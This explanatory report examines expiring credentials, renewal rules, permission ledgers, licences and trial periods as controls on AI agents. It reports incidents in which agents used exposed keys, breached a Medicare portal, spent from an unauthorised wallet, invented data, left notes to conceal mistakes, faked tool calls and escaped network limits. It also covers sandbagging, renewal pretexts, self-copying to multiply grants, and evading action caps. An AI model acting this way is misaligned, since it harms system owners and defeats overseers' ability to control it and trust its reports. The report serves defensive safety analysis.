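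However, an agent that reads the note still needs its own grant, and the server will refuse any expired token copied into the note. The danger is that the next agent may have a valid grant for its own task and follow the note's instructions. The note then works like prompt injection, except that an earlier agent wrote it.

Starting each task with an empty memory would remove notes in the agent's own files. It wouldn't help within a long task, where the agent needs the summaries, and a company can't clear a public website it doesn't run. These cases are also weak evidence of how common the problem is. OpenAI warned that its reports describe individual instances and aren't evidence of how often they occur, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

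### Getting a renewal on a pretext

Suppose the coding agent asks for another 20 minutes because its tests are failing. An agent that needs the time and an agent that only wants to keep its access would send the same request. The failing tests may be real in both cases, since the second agent can deliberately write a patch that fails.

Screening out pretexts for renewal is hard for the issuer. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 renewal requests, 10 are pretexts. A good reviewer refuses 90% of the pretexts and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest requests. The reviewer therefore makes 9 correct refusals and about 50 mistaken ones, so roughly 85% of refusals interrupt honest work. The company will be tempted to make the reviewer more lenient.

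An agent is also more likely to succeed if it can ask again. If each pretext has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The best defence is to make renewal depend on something other than the agent's argument for it. PORTICO, for example, issues a second grant for the same file only after a new event from a trusted source. A maximum task lifetime also limits what an agent can gain from a successful pretext. But if the company allows an extra hour for genuine delays, a dishonest agent can use that hour too.

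Letting another model decide would save human attention, but there are reasons to doubt that it would work well. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect, and didn't consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. On 6 October, a different grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

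This evidence is indirect because those models were grading tests, not deciding on renewals. But a renewal reviewer would have a similar job, judging an agent's conduct from records. It should use the host's log of tool calls, not the agent's account of its progress. IT-Online reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many instances of the model wrote summaries with instructions to conceal mistakes from the user.

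### Using access that nobody granted

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that had bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reported that some of the agents had used exposed passwords to get into online services.

Such cases can arise during routine tasks. One model was answering a question about earnings in a California county when it found an exposed API key and used it without authorisation, IT-Online reports. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up and presented them as data from the source. Kenneth DeGraff, an outside researcher, told Fortune (2026) that agents had been searching the open web for exposed keys and reusing them.

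During the Hugging Face episode, OpenAI's agents used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts at four other services. Engadget's *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other* reports that the agents used one account to relay outgoing traffic and another to store data. They only read from the remaining two.

In another case, on 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. The model questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned" because the wallet's details were public. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, according to Forlini.

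An expiry date on the agent's own token would have made no difference in any of these cases, because the agents were using someone else's credentials. An expiry date on the exposed credentials could have, because a key left in a public repository two years ago is dangerous only if it still works. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible during AISI's tests, which would not have worked if the token had already expired.

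Expiry therefore protects the owner of a credential, no matter which agent or person finds it. A company that runs agents can put short lifetimes on its own keys and remove old ones from its repositories. It can't do this for other organizations' or people's keys, so it also needs to limit which outside services its agents can reach.

### The Medicare portal

An agent may not need a credential. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It had been asked to research medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

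| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |

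Mediafax dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the access, counting from the American date. OpenAI took another 30 days to notify the Australian government. It emailed a public address for security tips, where nobody noticed the message until the next day.

According to OpenAI's email, which Information Age quotes, the agent ran commands on the server by sending them through the public part of the portal, which required no login. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

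An expiry date limits an agent only if the resource checks for a grant. The portal carried out the agent's instructions without checking for one, so the agent would have got the same result with a 5-minute token, an expired token or no token. The flaw remained exploitable for 88 days after the agent used it, until the agency took the portal offline.

In the escape of 20 September, Mediafax reports, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. Letting the agent's tokens expire wouldn't have closed that gap either.

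This is arguably the job of network rules and secure servers rather than an expiry date, but the owner of a server can't rely on limits set by the agent's operator. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency.

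### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

Some agents can edit their own code, switch to another model, run several modified versions of themselves, and return to an earlier version. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) ask what should happen to an agent's permissions when it does any of these things.

In one example, an agent may spend up to 100 units and run one production process at a time. It creates two modified versions of itself. Both changes are harmless, so a system that checks each version separately gives each one the original permissions. Together, the two versions can spend 200 units and run two processes at a time.

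Splitting an agent into two versions can also combine permissions in a way nobody approved. If one version is allowed to read sensitive data and the other is allowed to send messages outside, they can work together to leak the data. If the system recognises an agent by its code alone, rolling the agent back to an old version may also restore a grant that it had already used up or lost.

A time limit can fail in the same way. If every new version gets a fresh one-hour grant, an agent that updates itself every 50 minutes will never lose its permission.

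The remedy is a ledger that the agent can't alter. The ledger gives each version of the agent a new identity, even if its code matches an earlier version's, and records which version it came from. When an agent splits, its successors share what remains of its grant. The ledger retires the old version and activates the new ones in a single operation, so a crash can't leave both old and new active.

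For a spending limit, the rule is:

c + Σb ≤ B

B is the original limit, c is the total that all versions have spent, and Σb is the total that the active versions may still spend. Suppose the original agent has spent 30 of its 100 units when it splits into versions 1 and 2.

| Event | Total spent | Still available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the split | 30 | 70 for the original |
| After the split | 30 | 40 for A, 30 for B |
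| A spends 25 | 55 | 15 for A, 30 for B |
| A returns to the original code | 55 | 15 for the restored version, 30 for B |

The two right-hand columns always add up to 100. The same principle can apply to time if each successor keeps the original expiry time.

Withdrawing a permission from one version also cuts off every version descended from it. If a descendant is offline at the time, the ledger will block it when it next tries a protected action. It can regain authority only through a new grant from an independent source. A new version can't approve itself, because approval has to come from someone outside the control of whoever proposed the change.

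Zhu and Wang tested 32 decisions in two versions of their software, and all 64 results matched what they expected. They also reproduced the decisions around two existing self-modifying systems, using one modified agent from each. This is good evidence that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules would stop a determined agent in a real company.

The proofs also assume that every protected action goes through the ledger's checks and that the ledger has a record of every successor. An agent that copies itself to an outside machine gets no new authority from the ledger, but the copy can still use an exposed password or a server like the Medicare portal. The prototype doesn't verify who is calling it, so a real deployment would need to add that check.

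Sharing out the old grant correctly doesn't settle whether the new version should have it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes that after a relevant change to its model, prompt or memory, an agent should keep its authority only if current evidence supports trusting the changed version. This is sensible for a new model, but an agent's memory may change every few minutes, and somebody has to decide which of those changes need a new check.

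### Tasks that outlast their grants

METR measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

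These figures don't show how long an agent's grant needs to last, because an agent may work much faster or slower than a person. A 50% success rate is also too low for most unattended work. But agents do work alone for hours at a time. The agent that ran the chemistry instrument went nearly eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

An agent that runs for 16 hours on 5-minute tokens needs 191 renewals, and no engineer will consider each of them carefully, especially at night. A single 16-hour token avoids the renewals but allows 28,800 calls at 30 a minute. Automatic renewal allows the same number unless something triggers a refusal.

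Long tasks may also make the agent less reliable. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI found its model remembered instructions less reliably over long runs, and changed the model's training to address this. OpenAI's monitor can also pause a long session until the user reviews it and decides whether to continue, so work may stop overnight if the user is asleep.

The agent fixing the bug can edit and test its scratch copy all night under a long grant, then wait for an engineer before it gets a publishing token. This works because the risky step comes at the end. It wouldn't suit an agent that keeps a live service running overnight, which may have to make risky changes at any hour. For that agent, the company could approve a small set of reversible repairs in advance and call a person for anything else.

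### Ordinary errors and stolen tokens

This may give too much weight to the most capable and persistent agents. If most harm comes from ordinary mistakes and stolen tokens, expiry can be worthwhile even if those agents get round it.

A thief who finds an expired token in a log file can't argue for a renewal. An agent that confuses two servers can't damage the wrong one if its access to that server ended with yesterday's task. A theft can be serious even without a capable agent, since the Drift thieves used stored tokens to reach hundreds of companies without any help from the chatbot.

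There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of harm from agents by cause, so it is hard to say how much comes from unusually persistent agents. Detailed reports come mostly from AI developers searching their own test records, often for models without the usual safeguards. A company that loses its own data through an agent's mistake may never disclose it. The known cases therefore probably overstate persistent agents' share of the harm.

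Many of those cases also fall between an ordinary error and a determined attack. Kwon described the Australian breaches as accidental, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The agent was looking for spending figures, and the one with the exposed API key was looking for earnings figures. Neither agent had to plot against its operators or have its own grant extended to go beyond its permissions.

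A company would therefore do better to start with old keys than with the agent's working token. Putting an expiry date on a forgotten administrator password helps against thieves, careless staff and any agent that finds it, while cutting the token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes helps if somebody steals it.

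## Can the right to deploy an agent be limited to a period or a laboratory?

Governments and developers can limit the right to run an agent as well as the credentials it holds. European law includes some limits of this kind, AI companies voluntarily apply a version of them, and researchers have proposed stricter ones.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, largely exempts laboratory work. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Developers have two main routes for real-world testing.

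A regulatory sandbox, despite its name, isn't a computing environment. It is an arrangement in which a public authority supervises a developer's tests under an agreed plan. Article 60 allows real-world tests outside a sandbox for certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These were the terms in the 2024 text:

| | Regulatory sandbox (Articles 57 and 58) | Real-world test outside a sandbox (Article 60) |
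| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves | A national authority agrees a plan with the developer | The national market regulator approves the plan, and 30 days of silence counts as approval unless national law rules that out |
| Time limit | A period that suits the project's complexity and scale | As long as the test needs, up to six months |
| Extension | The authority can extend the period | The developer can add up to six months if it notifies the regulator first and explains why |
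| Withdrawal | The authority can suspend or end the tests if nothing reduces a serious risk enough | The regulator can suspend, end or change the test after a serious incident or a breach of the conditions |

An extension under Article 60 requires notice and a reason, but no new approval. This makes it closer to automatic renewal than to a second decision, although the regulator can still step in.

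Article 60 also requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. That is easy if the software only ranks applicants, but much harder if an agent emails them, because a correction doesn't undo a rejection somebody has already read.

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that member states now have until 2 August 2027, a year later than planned, to set up at least one sandbox each. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the EU's AI Office may also create a sandbox for the whole Union.

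Other changes widen access to both routes. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that the original Article 60 covered only systems classed as high-risk because of their purpose. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists three new provisions on testing and sandbox access that have applied since 2 August 2026. A developer should therefore check the amended text before relying on the 2024 time limits.

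The Omnibus may also have given companies less reason, for now, to ask for supervised trials of systems such as a hiring agent. According to Cooley, stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, don't have to meet the Act's main duties until 2 December 2027. Data protection and discrimination law still apply in the meantime. The bug-fixing agent would normally need neither route, because repairing ordinary software isn't a high-risk purpose under the Act.

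American states have started to oversee what AI developers do inside their laboratories, and Charnock and colleagues describe two such laws. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These laws impose reporting and auditing duties rather than time-limited licences.

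A court could go further. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If California wins, the ruling could affect what developers may do in their own laboratories, but it would come after the alleged harm.

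### Staged release limits who more than where

AI companies usually release a powerful model in stages. Their own staff use it first, then selected customers, then everyone else.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed this pattern. In August 2026, the company said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached its "critical" level for cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the critical rating and said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

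Two days later, OpenAI began giving the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to release it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a programme, Daybreak, that will gradually give more organisations access with looser cyber safeguards.

These rules mainly control who can ask Astra for what, which reduces the number of people who could misuse the cyber functions. But choosing a trustworthy tester doesn't confine the tester's agent to a particular network. If the agent moves from a practice target to a real company, the tester's own sandbox and network rules have to stop it. Somebody who steals the tester's login may also get the restricted functions.

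The first stage also isn't necessarily the safest. Charnock and colleagues point out that internal agents may have fewer guardrails than public ones, and may have access to model weights, safety tests and the systems that launch training runs. A developer's least-tested agents can therefore have some of their widest permissions while they are restricted to internal use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing.

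### Certificates and caps on autonomous action

A licence could instead depend on how independently an agent works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the approver level, the agent works alone unless it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs consent. At the observer level, the user can only watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

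Feng and colleagues propose certificates that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. They think the observer level may be justified in a closed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world. A certificate could therefore let the coding agent work unattended in its virtual machine but require a person's approval before it publishes.

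To get a certificate, the developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and evidence that it stays at or below the claimed level. The body, which could be a government agency, a charity or a company, would also run its own private tests. The certificate would become invalid if the agent or its environment changed. Adding a tool for editing databases, for example, would require a renewal, although the issuer could handle minor updates quickly.

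The certificate has no end date, so an agent that never changes could stay certified indefinitely, even after attackers learn new ways to manipulate its model. A fixed expiry date would solve this and take little effort to add.

Feng and colleagues don't describe how anyone would enforce the certificates. Other developers and agents could read them and refuse to deal with an agent that has none, or a law could require certificates. A developer could evade the system by adding a tool without telling the issuer. A company might also break the rules by accident if its supplier updates the model without notice.

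*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting the number of actions an agent takes in a row. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is concerned with catastrophic risks from agents that plan far ahead. Developers can exclude actions that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a weapon, but they can't foresee what thousands of harmless-looking actions might achieve together. They also can't observe the whole state of the world to check whether it has become unsafe, so the limit applies to the number of actions, which they can count.

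The proposed rule extends an agent's permission one action at a time. If experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, a sequence of T actions counts as acceptable, and the agent may take that many before a person gets involved. The regulator would need similar experience with T actions before allowing T + 1.

Taken literally, this would be slow. Going from 100 actions to 1,000 would take 900 steps, or more than 17 years at one step a week. A regulator would have to take larger steps, but then it would be harder to argue that the new limit is almost the same as the old one. Osogami accepts that the rule would slow the growth of autonomy and says this is the intention.

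A regulator would enforce the cap by reviewing the agent's permitted actions, its limit and the safety evidence before deployment. Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, with legal penalties for developers who break the rules. It would be safer for the host to count the actions, since a misbehaving agent might not stop.

The easiest way to evade a cap on actions is to make each action bigger. If a coding agent writes a script of 500 commands and runs it, that could count as only one action. A developer can also divide the work among several agents. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents that start cooperating by chance. OpenAI's agents did this when they found one another's notes on Artifactory.

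### Chip licences and outside assessors

Both of those proposals rely heavily on the developer's honesty, and a licence built into the hardware would rely on it less. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes AI chips that run at full capacity only with a valid licence. The licence covers a set amount of computation, measured by a meter on the chip. When the owner has used that amount, the chip slows down or stops until the owner gets a new licence.

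The meter could count clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A chip running at a billion cycles a second, for example, would use about 2.6 quadrillion cycles in 30 days of continuous use. A licence for that many cycles would last longer than 30 days if the chip were idle some of the time.

The provider signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature. Each licence names one chip, so the owner can't use it on another. It also has a serial number, so the chip can refuse old licences. Intel already sells licences that unlock certain functions on its chips, so the basic idea is commercially practical.

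O'Gara and colleagues leave open who should issue the licences. The issuer could be a government, a developer or several parties together. Smaller licences would give the issuer more chances to refuse, but would need renewing more often. An owner might try to evade the system by tampering with the meter, bypassing the mechanism that slows the chip, or using chips made without that mechanism. The last problem grows every year because manufacturers keep producing large numbers of such chips, and a design with the mechanism could take several years to reach production.

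Hardware could also help check a chip's location. A server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. But an agent running on a chip in the right laboratory can still break into a company's computers on another continent. The meter also can't distinguish an internal test from a public service, so chip licences are better suited to limiting the total amount of AI computation than to keeping one agent in a laboratory.

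Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded outside evaluators, who would check whether an agent's actual permissions, including its tools, credentials, data and computing power, match its task. They would also review how staff expand these permissions, because a temporary exception can become permanent at that stage.

METR tried the general approach at Anthropic in March 2026. One employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One was that the system missed all calls made by sub-agents. The exercise tested monitoring and was not a full review of permissions.

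The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, but the arrangement is voluntary and the evaluators cannot withdraw an agent's permission. Charnock and colleagues want them to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and take serious concerns to the company's board, with government involvement as the system matures. A developer could weaken the process by narrowing its scope, denying access or redacting unfavorable findings. Some contracts might let the developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Permissions can also change the day after an inspection, which is why Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment.

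### What a clean trial can prove

Under all of these schemes, someone must eventually decide whether an agent has behaved well enough to get wider rights. A clean record is some evidence that it has, but weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose the coding agent completes 1,000 laboratory tasks without a failure. If tasks are independent and each has the same probability p of failing, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The trial is therefore good evidence against failure rates above roughly 3 in 1,000, but an agent with that rate would still cause about 30 failures in 10,000 production tasks.

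Rare failures are even easier to miss. If break-ins occurred in about one in 23,500 runs, as they did in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a trial of 1,000 runs would have about a 96% chance of finding none.

This calculation also assumes that production work resembles the trial. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a rule for cases where it might not. They first list every kind of evidence that a claim about deployment needs. They then grade each kind as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and limit the whole claim to the lowest grade:

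L(D) = min e(d), for every d in Rel(D)

D is the claim, Rel(D) is the set of evidence it needs, and e(d) is the grade for one kind of evidence. One example is an agent that does well on mock websites and tools. The records of its behaviour may be complete and the results repeatable, so those kinds of evidence get strong grades. But if nobody has tested whether permission checks would contain the agent when it uses real accounts, the claim that it is safe on real accounts gets the grade "absent". The tests support only the narrower claim that it can complete tasks with the permissions it had in the sandbox.

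The same method works for the bug-fixing agent. Suppose the company wants to let it publish to production after three clean months in the laboratory. The grades might look like this:

| Evidence the claim needs | What the trial provided | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A full record of the agent's actions | The host logged every tool call | Strong |
| Behaviour under attack | Testers planted a few instructions in bug reports | Weak |
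| Similarity to production | The agent worked with invented customers and light traffic | Weak |
| Limits on its access to production | Nobody tested them | Absent |

Another three months of the same trial would leave the overall grade at "absent". A week of testing the production server's access checks could achieve more, but after that the company would have to improve both weak grades to make the claim stronger.

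The rule doesn't give a probability of harm, and an agent with strong grades throughout may still be unsafe. Someone also has to decide which evidence is necessary, and a company in a hurry could leave out whatever it lacks. Singh and colleagues require a written reason for each choice and forbid dropping a requirement because its grade is inconvenient.

A company can also change the claim it has to support. If the production server accepts only patches that an engineer has approved, the company has to show that the server enforces this rule and that engineers read what they approve. This is usually easier to test than the original claim that the agent would never publish a bad patch alone.

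Singh and colleagues apply the same caution to regulatory sandboxes. Taking part in one proves that a regulator supervised the work, but it doesn't validate the technology.

### Agents that can tell they are in a test

The inference is even weaker if the agent behaves differently because it knows about the trial. Osogami warns that an agent could act harmlessly when it recognises a test, or delay harmful behaviour until a date by which it expects to be in use. Waiting would be especially easy if the trial had a fixed, published end date.

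Some evidence suggests that current models have the necessary skills. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that Astra can deliberately underperform in tests when prompted to, without being caught even by monitors designed to detect this. Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 at doing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and at controlling the reasoning it does write. These findings don't show that Astra hides its abilities without being prompted.

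Laboratory tests may also overstate how dangerous an agent would be in ordinary use, because an agent may behave worse when it thinks the situation isn't real, as Claude Mythos 5 did with its malicious package.

The records of a trial may also be wrong. In the Hugging Face case, according to Charnock and colleagues, some agents learned to fake their tool calls, so the transcripts no longer matched what they had done. METR and Redwood found these techniques in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, and estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. A company that judged those agents by their transcripts could have mistaken a bad trial for a clean one. Companies should compare transcripts with logs that the agent can't edit, such as the test server's.

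Assessors can make tests harder for an agent to recognize by using copies of real past tasks and varying when they test. An agent may still recognize them, because a test of something dangerous has to differ from real use in some way.

### The case for trial periods, and the cost of waiting

A trial period is still a good idea, mainly because the permission ends if nobody acts. To end an agent's permanent rights, a company has to notice a problem, argue about it and then take something away from people who have come to rely on it. If the rights last three months, the people who want to keep the agent have to make the case for renewing them.

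Limited real-world use also produces evidence that a laboratory can't, such as how staff respond to the agent's mistakes. Singh and colleagues place supervised field trials after simulation for this reason, but note that these trials can cause real harm and expose private data.

Keeping an agent in the laboratory delays its benefits. Suppose the coding agent would save engineers ten hours a week. Another 13 weeks in the laboratory would forgo 130 hours of savings. If a serious production failure would take 500 hours to repair, and nothing else is at stake, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that failure by at least 26 percentage points. For most bug fixes, the delay won't lower it that much. If the failure could expose every customer's records, a far smaller reduction would justify the wait.

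Delay can also reduce safety. Limiting Astra's cyber functions to a few testers keeps them from many attackers, but also from defenders who aren't among them. If a developer replaces its model every three months, a six-month trial will end with evidence about a model that is no longer in use. A company that waits while its competitors deploy may also lose customers to them. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar problem with voluntary assessments, which expose developers that cooperate, but not those that refuse, to legal and reputational risks.

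But moving too quickly also causes delays. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had "temporarily slowed model development" and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

For the bug fix, the company could let the agent publish to production for three months, with an engineer approving each patch. Before renewing that right, the company should improve the weakest evidence rather than just count the weeks without trouble. If it changes the model or adds a tool during the three months, it should repeat the tests that the change affects. The agent should go back to the test server until it passes them.
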